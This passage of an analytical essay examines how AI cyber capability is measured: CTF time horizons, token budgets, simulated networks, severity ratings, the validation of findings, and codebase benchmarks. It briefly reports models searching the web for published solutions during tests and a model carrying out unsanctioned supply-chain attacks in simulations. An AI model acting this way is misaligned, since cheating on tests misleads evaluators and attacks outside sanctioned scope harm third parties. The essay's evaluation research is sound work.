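| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Short terminal commands |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Turning a description into a command |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Beginners' CTF exercises |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | University CTF competitions |
| CyBench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | International CTF competitions |

In Peters's tests, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. Peters compared the six minutes with the roughly one hour that METR had reported for software tasks. The gap is wider for OpenAI's o3, which both tested. METR measured its horizon at 1 hour 50 minutes, at least eighteen times Peters's result.

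The human times probably explain a lot of this gap. For CyBench, Peters used the "first blood" time, which is how long the first team took to solve the exercise in the original competition. He estimated most of the other times with help from a language model, using CyBench exercises as reference points for the other two CTF sets. A reader objected that a typical expert would be slower than the fastest team, and Peters agreed that this could account for a significant part of the gap.

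METR's curve depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the length of the task. If typical experts need four times as long as the winning team on every task, the horizon therefore rises fourfold, from 6 minutes to 24, with the same model results. Experts would have to need ten times as long for the horizon to reach METR's hour. First-blood times can also overstate how long a task takes, since a team may work on other exercises first.

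Peters also let the models use a tool only 15 times on each InterCode exercise and 25 times on each of the harder ones, including a CyBench exercise that took the winning team about seven and a half hours. He suspects that attacks are harder for models than programming is, because one wrong step can ruin an attack without any sign of what went wrong, while a programmer usually gets an error message.

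Other problems would have made the estimated horizon too long. Many of the exercises were almost certainly in the models' training data, and Peters caught the models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their access.

Six minutes also falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer software tasks were barely harder for AI. If the same is true of security tasks, a model with a six-minute horizon may be almost as capable as one with a twenty-minute horizon.

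### Ten professionals and a three-hour horizon

In a later update, Peters noted that all the longer tasks had come from CTF competitions. To address this, he and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities in real software. They also planned several attempts per task and time estimates from a security professional. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that grants for this period led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia.

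Lyptus used the advertisement *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* to recruit professionals for paid work on tasks matched to their skills. Ten took part. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main results from Lyptus's report, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. The two newest models were above both trends.

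Model progress alone can't account for the rise from six minutes to three hours. The best model in Peters's note came out in April 2025, ten months before the two models Lyptus ranked highest. At one doubling every 5.7 months, six minutes would have grown to about 20, and the new figure is nine times that. Part of the difference may be because the newest models beat the trend, but most of it probably comes from the changes in method.

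Those results came from attempts limited to two million tokens each. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the larger budget. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, describes the larger run as a rerun of the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model got a second attempt as well as a larger budget. The worked example in "What a time horizon measures and where it stands" gave the probability of success as h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t the expert time. By that formula, an agent with a 3.1-hour horizon succeeds on about 29% of attempts at a 7.5-hour task. With two independent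 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 50%, so a second attempt alone could raise the measured horizon to 7.5 hours.

The true effect of the second chance is probably smaller, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, but it could still account for a good part of the increase. Rerunning every task with ten million tokens, including the ones the model had already solved, would show how much the budget contributed.

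### AISI's suite and its ceiling

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, often before their release. It estimates time horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Some involve attacking a website, and others involve reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts have been timed on over a third of the tasks, and the other times are expert estimates.

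AISI mostly reports 80% horizons and allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with this budget. Since 50% horizons are usually four to six times longer, its 50% horizon would have been between 64 and 96 minutes. That fits reasonably well with the three hours that Lyptus measured, using a similar token budget, for models released five months later.

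In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure their horizons properly.

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

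A perfect record on six tasks gives very little information about the task length at which success would start to fall. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of six ten-hour tasks. The same formula predicts one or two failures in the 30 attempts if the model's 50% horizon is 200 hours, and about a third of a failure if it is 1,000 hours. An evaluator who saw no failures could not confidently tell which horizon the model had. The curve may also have a different shape at those lengths, and AISI has no tasks long enough to check.

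Length is also only part of what makes a security task hard. An exercise that takes a specialist an hour may still be too hard for almost everyone else because it depends on an obscure trick. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level CTF exercises with up to 50 million tokens, while a later version had a perfect record on the longest tasks with a twentieth of the tokens. The later version was stronger, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

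In a later analysis of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow suite as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. This comparison puts GLM-5.2 four months behind without relying on how long humans take, but it doesn't show how long a task either model could handle.

### How the token budget moves a horizon

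A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to an answer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Attempts with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

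AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds between five and six points.

The formula from the worked example turns this into a change in the horizon. Say the tasks take an expert 24 hours.

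| Token budget | Success on 24-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 1.3 hours |
| 50 million | 30% | 10.3 hours |

The horizon becomes eight times longer with no change to the model, and forecasts change too. If GPT-5.3 Codex has a horizon of 3.1 hours and horizons double every 5.7 months, models will reach 40 hours, the length of the shortest audit in "How long an audit takes", about 21 months after its release in February 2026. If its horizon is 10.5 hours, models will reach 40 hours about 11 months after its release.

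Nobody has found the point at which using more tokens stops improving results on security tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. By contrast, on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of making changes to real codebases, going from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. Persistence may simply help more when searching for a way into a system than when writing a known change.

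Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so a low limit understates the progress between generations. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million because using the same budget for every model allows comparisons over time, and because the newest models succeed so often without a limit that it can't calculate a horizon.

For an audit, 2.5 million tokens is very little. Reading about 250,000 lines of code once would use all of them. An agent would get through less code than that, because McFadyen and colleagues count both the model's input and its output, and an agent usually takes in its earlier steps again each time it acts. An agent that carries 100,000 tokens from step to step would use 2.5 million in 25 steps.

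### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also has two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The agent starts with access to part of the network and must reach a final objective. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. In tests AISI reported in May 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

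These results are better evidence than a CTF score that an agent can do long work, because the agent has to use what it learned in one step to carry out later ones. An agent that could not recover from mistakes would have to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time to finish 32 steps 60% of the time. At 96.3% per step, it would finish only 30% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so their success rate at each step may be lower, but the calculation shows how a small difference in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks.

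AISI leaves the ranges off the horizon chart because two are too few, and a completion rate can't be converted into a horizon without a reliable estimate of how long an expert would take. The networks are also small and have no defenders, while a real intruder might have to avoid detection through all 32 steps.

More tokens helped most models here as well. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five were still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it. Mythos Preview levelled off near the end of the range.

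A model that does well on short tasks can still do poorly on long operations. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model with the 3.1-hour horizon, did well on individual tasks in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, the company's test of longer operations. Irregular found that the model's performance dropped when a task needed prolonged coordination or quick decisions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the next model completed some of the scenarios. AISI's comparison of open-weight models shows a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow suite but seven months behind on the ranges, where it only matched Claude Opus 4.5.

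### How these tasks differ from an audit

All these tests put the model in the attacker's position. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a talk about work with Peters and Payne, Miller (2026) left open whether the same trend holds for defensive work and how to measure it. An audit is defensive work, although auditors use many of the attacker's methods.

| Feature | CTF exercise | Simulated network | Audit |
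|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a flaw? | Yes, and the player knows it | Yes, a way through exists | Unknown |
| Material | A small, self-contained system | A small network | Often hundreds of thousands of lines |
| End | The flag | The final objective | Usually the end of the paid time |
| Attacker and goal | Given | Given | The auditor must work them out |
| Result | One correct answer | One completed attack | A list of findings with severities |

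An agent that knows a flaw exists has reason never to accept that the code is sound. This attitude is right for a competition but could be harmful in an audit of code like Discord's encryption library, where Trail of Bits found no security issues. An agent that keeps looking until it has something to report will eventually report something false. Knowing that a flaw exists also doesn't make it easy to see, as the experiment with the holiday program showed.

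Some of Lyptus's tasks use real software, so the difference in size is smaller for them than for AISI's. Even so, an agent with a particular vulnerability to exploit can ignore most of a codebase, while an auditor has to decide what to ignore and may be wrong.

An agent in a CTF exercise also gets feedback on whether it has succeeded, and in the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, it could try again if it had failed. They measured the effect of such feedback on other kinds of test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and by 9 when it wasn't. On two tests where models could run code as they worked, the feedback made no significant difference.

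The effect on an audit probably depends on the flaw. An agent can test for itself whether a forged cookie works, but it can't settle a question about the threat model, such as what support staff should be able to open, by running the program. Such questions never come up in a CTF exercise, because the organisers have already decided who the attacker is and what counts as a break-in.

The threat model also limits what an auditor may touch. An agent gets the same credit for a flag whether or not it stayed within those limits. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on outside software that the target relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A client would presumably hold such attacks against an auditor, however good the findings were.

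None of these time horizons includes a penalty for false findings or credit for putting the worst flaw first. If an agent solves an exercise on 30% of attempts at $10 each, a solution costs about $33, because the flag shows which attempts succeeded at no extra cost. Audit findings have no such check, so when 30% of them are real, somebody still has to examine them all, and an engineer's time will soon cost more than the tokens.

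The exercises are harder than an audit in one respect, because a player has to build a working attack, while an auditor can often report a flaw after showing that an attacker could reach it. An agent might therefore find flaws in an audit that it couldn't exploit in a competition.

A security horizon is most useful for predicting how well models will do on the parts of an audit that resemble an exercise. Once someone has picked out a suspicious component, recent models can probably answer many specific questions about it that would take an expert a working day. Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex most helpful in vulnerability research when the task was clearly defined. The second premise of the 2025 argument is out of date for this kind of work.

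Discoveries of real vulnerabilities have risen along with the scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations, and found totals 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. More people may also have been searching, and a count of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws remain.

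The horizon doesn't predict recall or precision on a whole codebase. An agent could exploit every flaw it looks at and still miss most of the flaws in the codebase because it looked in the wrong places. The tasks are also shorter than the public audits. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours and the longest in Peters's sets took the winning team 25, while the shortest public audit took 40. Adding 40-hour CTF exercises would close the gap in length but wouldn't test whether an agent can choose what to examine, so the tests on real codebases matter more for this question.

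## Which findings count

When an AI audits a real codebase, the evaluator has to decide which findings deserve credit, because there is no flag to prove success as there is in a capture-the-flag exercise. The 2025 argument was about important flaws. A flaw is important if it is real, an attacker in the threat model can reach it, and the attack would do serious harm.

A flaw can pass one of these three tests and fail another. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw that Claude Mythos found in a test by the software security company Echo. Just 512 bytes of bad input can shut down a program that uses a popular JavaScript package to add files to an archive. The package treats such input as a warning almost everywhere, but in one place it produces an error that bypasses the program's own error handling. Anyone can confirm that the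 flaw is real by running the package on the bad input. Whether an attacker can reach it depends on the program, since one may archive files from strangers while another archives only its own logs. The harm varies too, because an outage matters more at a hospital than on a hobbyist's photo site.

Broad definitions of a vulnerability don't require that an attacker could reach the flaw or cause harm with it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, defines a vulnerability as a "weakness that could potentially be exploited" and gives examples such as relying on a library with known flaws. A scanner can correctly report that a program includes such a library even if the program never calls the flawed part.

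### Severity scores

Most published severity ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. The rater answers fixed questions, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs special access, and how much data the attacker could read or change. A formula turns the answers into a score. Scores of 9 and above are critical, 7 to 8.9 high, 4 to 6.9 medium, and below 4 low.

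Two raters can apply the formula correctly and still disagree, because the answers depend on how people run the software. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects, and 27 of the resulting flaws later got an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares the model's ratings with those from independent scorers and the maintainers:

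| Severity | Model's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's was higher for 13 of those. In Temporal Server, which manages automated workflows, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows and rated the flaw critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. The model rated a flaw in the storage server MinIO critical, while an outside security firm rated it high and MinIO rated it medium. That attack requires the cluster's root token and only lets the attacker read data.

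According to the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 reviews. The corresponding figure for the 27 catalogued flaws is 48%. Differences between the flaws may explain the gap, but contractors working from the code and the model's report may also have accepted the report's assumptions about the attacker. Maintainers know more about how people deploy their software, but they have some reason to prefer low severity ratings.

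### Recall and precision when minor flaws count

Suppose a codebase has 20 known important flaws and a tool reports 60 findings. Of these, 12 match the known flaws, 18 are real but minor, and 30 are false. The tool's recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its precision is 20% if only important flaws count and 50% if any real flaw does. A client deciding what to fix tonight needs the 20% figure, while a maintainer happy to fix small bugs may care more about the 50%.

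A model can also have high precision but very low recall. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, from the code-scanner vendor Semgrep, tested models on one kind of missing permission check, the kind that lets a user see a stranger's order. Mythos had a precision of 80.0% but found only 13.9% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, with a precision only 3.5 percentage points lower. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own harness, so it could not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

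The list of known flaws can be incomplete as well. In the example, the evaluator may have called a finding false only because it wasn't on the list. If 5 of those 30 findings turn out to be important flaws that nobody had listed, the codebase has 25 known important flaws and the tool found 17 of them. Its recall rises to 68%, and its precision on important flaws to 28%. Snyk, another security company, compared language models with its own scanner and warned that the score measures agreement with that scanner, since a finding the scanner missed may be valid. The scoring was also lenient, because a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw even in the wrong file.

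An evaluator can also test for false alarms by giving the reviewer code that the maintainers have already fixed. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that when independent researchers tried similar models, the ones that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in the patched code. The Decoder reports that the security company AISLE gave eight models the code around a memory bug in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight caught it. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them would also have flagged the corrected code.

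### How to confirm a finding

A reviewer can confirm a finding by triggering the flaw in a running copy of the software. This works best when the flaw causes a crash, which is easy to detect automatically. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put only 8.0% of its AI system's findings in the categories that fuzzing is good at exposing, such as memory errors and denial of service. For most of Unit 42's findings, a reviewer would probably need a sign other than a crash that the flaw had been triggered.

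Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, usually without crashing. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four open-source projects containing 21 known bugs in total. They counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input on which the old version and the repaired one behaved differently.

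Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that an agent reviewing the source code found 11 of the 21 bugs. It found 20 when the researchers also stated the rule that the code broke. Much of the difficulty was therefore working out what the software was supposed to do. Some newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code, so part of the success may be due to memory.

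This method needs a repaired version to compare against, which nobody has for a new flaw. The same experiment also produced 316 findings that weren't on the list, and the researchers used a language model to judge them. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189, which is good independent evidence that those were real. Anthropic was reporting the other 127 to maintainers, and until they reply, the only evidence that those are real is the language model's assessment.

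Validation can also reject real flaws. In one trial, Claude Mythos 5 identified 13 of the known bugs by reading the code, then checked them with a symbolic execution engine, a program that works out which inputs would lead to a given result. The engine confirmed two, so an evaluator who counted only confirmed findings would have discarded 11 real bugs.

Expert reviewers can assess flaws that are hard to trigger, but they are expensive and can be wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) quotes Cisco's guidance on using these models, which describes their claims as "fluent, confident, plausible". A hurried reviewer might accept a false claim for that reason.

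Measured precision also depends on which findings reviewers check. Anthropic's search of 281 projects produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. External security firms reviewed 1,900 and judged 1,726 of them (90.8%) real. Echo points out that those 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. If none of the other 21,119 were real, the precision of the whole search would be 7.5%, and if all of them were, it would be 99%. The true figure is surely between the two, but the reviewed sample can't narrow the range unless it resembles the rest.

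Maintainers know what their software is supposed to do and usually decide its threat model. By late May 2026, they had acknowledged 1,451 of the 1,596 reports they received from the same search, according to Help Net Security. A maintainer can acknowledge a report without agreeing that it describes a vulnerability, let alone an important one. Maintainers can also reject a real flaw because they misunderstand it or are tired of reports, and their standards change, as curl's did in 2026.

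### Three models on the same code

Echo's November 2026 comparison shows how many findings can be dropped between a first scan and a confirmed list. Echo tested Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the same harness on the same three open-source projects: two Java libraries and a JavaScript package. Each model searched each project once.

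IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) carries Echo's own announcement of the results. Infosecurity Magazine and Smith give some of the intermediate counts:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| First reported by the models | 446 |
| Left after cleanup | 152 |
| Distinct issues | 121 |
| Distinct issues rated high or critical by the models | 55 |
| Worked in an automated test attack | 42 |
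| Still high or critical after the test | 31 |

Echo's announcement says that 26% of the findings were confirmed as high or critical severity. That is 31 out of 121, but the models had rated 66 of the 121 below high. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, told Smith that 31 out of 55, or 56%, is the fairer measure. Of the other 24, 13 didn't work and 11 worked but did less damage than the model had predicted. Echo never tested the issues rated medium or low, so the number of real flaws among the 121 is unknown.

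Of the 121 issues, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Agreement between models wasn't strong evidence that a finding was good. All three had flagged eight of the 446 initial findings, and Echo's filtering removed seven of those eight.

The models also differed on what counts as a flaw. For one issue in the JavaScript package, which has more than 350 million downloads a month, GLM-5.3 rated the severity critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified the behaviour as documented. Echo's automated validation rated it low. Classifying the behaviour as documented goes beyond a disagreement about harm, because it raises the question of whether there is a flaw at all. Only the package's maintainers can say what they meant the documentation to promise.

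Models can miss a flaw for different reasons. Saggie told Smith that, in the case of the 512-byte input, GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. Reading more of the code would have helped GLM-5.3, but not necessarily GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since even one model can find different flaws each time it runs, as Cloudflare's agent did. In a test described by PentesterLab (2026), the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs combined found substantially more of the flaws than a single run did. Echo ran each model only once per project, so we can't tell from its data which differences come from the models and which from variation between runs. SRLabs found that four models together covered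 many more types of vulnerability than any one of them, which makes it more likely that the models do differ.

GLM-5.3 wrote the test attacks used to validate all three models' findings, though Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. A test may therefore have failed because the attack was bad rather than because the finding was false. Echo also has a commercial interest in concluding that one model isn't enough, because it sells a service that runs several models on the same code.

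### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The overlap between searches gives a rough idea of how much they all missed, as with the two reviewers in "How long an audit takes". Biologists call this method capture-recapture. Extending it to three searches is straightforward if every model has the same chance p of finding any issue, independently of the others. If the code contains N issues, we should expect:

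- N(1 − p)³ that no model finds;
- 3Np(1 − p)² that exactly one model finds;
- 3Np²(1 − p) that exactly two models find.

Squaring the number that one model found, then dividing by three times the number that two models found, gives N(1 − p)³, the number nobody found. With Echo's counts, this is 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167. The usual formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, writes the same quantity in a slightly different way and adds the issues already seen:

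121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288

Echo published only the counts, and the estimate of 288 is calculated from them. The same assumptions imply that each model found about one issue in six, and that all three should have found 1.3 issues in common. They found one, so those assumptions fit the counts surprisingly well.

Fitting the counts doesn't make 288 the number of flaws, because many of the 121 are unconfirmed. A false finding is usually one model's own mistake, so it adds to the 100 without adding to the 20. The formula squares the 100, which makes the effect larger. In Echo's tests, 13 of 55 findings failed completely, or 24%. If 24 of the 100 single-model findings are false and all the others are real, the estimate becomes:

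97 + (2/3) × 76² / (2 × 20) ≈ 193

Removing 24 false findings lowers the estimated total by about 95. The estimate can also be too low if the models mostly find the same easy flaws, as with human reviewers. If the models look for different kinds of flaw, their findings will overlap less than the formula assumes and the estimate will be too high. For an audit, counting only the confirmed severe flaws would be better, but there are just 31 of them, so the overlaps would be very small and the estimate uncertain.

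### curl and Firefox

The best public record of how maintainers judge AI findings comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and an earlier post about Mythos describe both useful and disappointing results. Before Mythos, the project had used several AI tools, mainly AISLE's, OpenAI's Codex Security and the scanner from ZeroPath, Valentine's company. Over eight to ten months, their findings led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities.

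In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the results. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost none of these were false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than earlier AI tools and called the hype around it mainly marketing. He still considers AI tools in general much better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers.

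By contrast, Anthropic's search of Mozilla's Firefox browser found 22 vulnerabilities in about two weeks. In a later experiment, Mythos Preview started from 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine and produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. But Epoch AI warns against confusing the discovery of vulnerabilities with the development of attacks. In this experiment the model started from a known crash, and Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, so the 181 successes can't be compared with the single flaw in curl.

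Several things could explain why the search of Firefox found more than the scan of curl. Stenberg's explanation is that curl had been carefully maintained for decades and earlier tools had already found many of its easier bugs. Anthropic's team also spent two weeks on Firefox, while an outsider scanned curl only once. A browser is also much larger than curl and runs code from every website its user visits, so an attacker can easily reach its JavaScript engine. The same programming mistake could therefore be a vulnerability in Firefox but an ordinary bug in curl, whose policy excludes many attacks through the command line.

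The Mythos scan of curl very likely missed many vulnerabilities that were in the code in May. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg had expected about thirty to be published by midsummer, so the team probably confirmed around fifty more after that, though some may have been in new code. Few if any of the missed vulnerabilities would count as important by the three tests. As of late May, curl's most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023.

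A larger batch of findings arrived on 5 November from OSS Scanner, a service by which Anthropic scans open-source projects. As Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes, it claimed 45 vulnerabilities, one medium and the rest low. The maintainers decided as follows:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

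Precision is 91% if any real bug counts, 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and zero if only high-severity or critical flaws count. The completely wrong finding came with a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Part of the low confirmation rate comes from curl's own rules. The project had recently raised its requirements for low severity, so it now treats the least likely problems as ordinary bugs more often. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Curl now assesses low- and medium-severity reports in public, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* Stenberg invites outsiders to comment on the assessments, so they can challenge a maintainer's verdict.

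### The cost of triage

In May 2026, curl received more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg spent nearly all his working days on them. For each report, he had to check whether the claim was true and how much it mattered. If it was true, he also had to write a fix, find out when the flaw had entered the code and explain it to users. The reports were much better than those of earlier years, but a good report takes longer to dismiss than an obviously bad one.

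Searching for flaws costs little compared with checking the findings. Echo's nine runs cost about $355 in total, including $303 for Mythos. At an assumed two hours each, checking the 121 distinct issues would take an engineer 242 hours, twice the median length of the public audits in "How long an audit takes". Even at 15 minutes each, it would take about 30 hours. Running each model several times would find more flaws but also lengthen the list of issues to check.

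Better information about the software can reduce this work. According to Axios, Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of the AI findings in its own products were false positives, but the rate fell as the company adapted the model to the environment it was searching. Stricter filtering also saves time but may discard real flaws.

Many companies already have more findings than they can handle. In a July 2026 Echo survey of over 80 senior security leaders in the United States, 37% said the biggest barrier to making their software supply chains safer was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection. Teams with too many findings have to decide what to look at first, and the models' severity ratings are a poor guide.

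## Tests of AI on whole codebases and live systems

To interpret an AI system's score for finding vulnerabilities, we need to know how much the evaluators told it beforehand. For the file-sharing service in "Threat models and how to judge one", they could give an agent any of these briefs:

| What the agent learns | Brief |
|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | "Support staff can open a customer's file without consent. Demonstrate it." |
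| The flaw's location | "Check the function `open_file` for flaws." |
| That some flaw exists | "This service has at least one serious flaw. Find it." |
| Nothing about flaws | "Audit this service." |

*CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent a description of a past vulnerability, and the agent must write an input that triggers it. The benchmark covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies which files each model should examine, never more than seven, with a median total of 911 lines. Its 95 vulnerabilities were all found by the security company AISLE using its own AI, so it leaves out every flaw that AI missed. The best of ten small, cheap models found 65 of the 95 in four passes. That is a lot for the price, but the researchers had already chosen what to read, which is part of an auditor's job.

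Hints like these make a large difference. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which hints raised an agent's score for exploiting flaws from 65.2% to 95.7%. An auditor has to decide where to look and what counts as a flaw. An agent faces the same problem only if its brief says at most that a flaw exists, and even that is a hint. Every task in the benchmarks below contains a flaw, whether or not the brief mentions it, so the benchmarks can't show whether an agent would wrongly report a flaw in sound code.

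### Whole codebases

EVMbench's detection task comes closest to a professional audit. It uses smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes how the agent audits a repository and gets credit for each serious flaw that human auditors had reported in it. Most of the flaws come from Code4rena, which runs contests where independent auditors search the same code for a fixed period. OpenAI's page lists 117 flaws from 40 audits, while Peng and colleagues count 120.

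Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall in the original test, at 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Peng and colleagues reran the task in early March 2026 with 26 combinations of model, settings and harness. Claude Opus 4.6 led again, finding 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%), ten points ahead of the next model. Changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to five points. The newest models in the rerun date from February 2026, so today's models would probably score higher.

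Claude Opus 4.6 was the only agent to notice a subtle flaw in a Coinbase wallet. An instruction to remove an owner by their position in a list could be replayed on a second blockchain, where somebody else might hold that position. But no agent found either of the flaws in the Sequence project, and Claude Opus 4.6 described one of the vulnerable parts as secure in its report, which could do a client more harm than not mentioning it. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes stopped after identifying one issue instead of auditing the rest of the code.

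EVMbench measures an agent's recall against a list of vulnerabilities that many auditors found between them. Any one of those auditors probably found only part of the list, so a recall of 47.5% doesn't show whether the agent is better or worse than a single expert.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), from the company Collinear AI, tested much newer models on 250 tasks in eight programming languages, made by planting flaws in real open-source projects. The agent received the repository and a description of its threat model, but not the type of flaw, its location or the number of vulnerable places. It had an hour to find and repair the flaw. A program then checked whether the researchers' attacks still worked and whether the software still did its job.

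| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

These scores understate how often the agents found the flaw, because an agent that found it but repaired it incorrectly failed the task. In other ways the test is easier than an audit. It gives the agent a threat model and does not penalise changes to sound code as long as the software still works. An agent could therefore pass by strengthening everything that looked weak, without knowing which part was vulnerable. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

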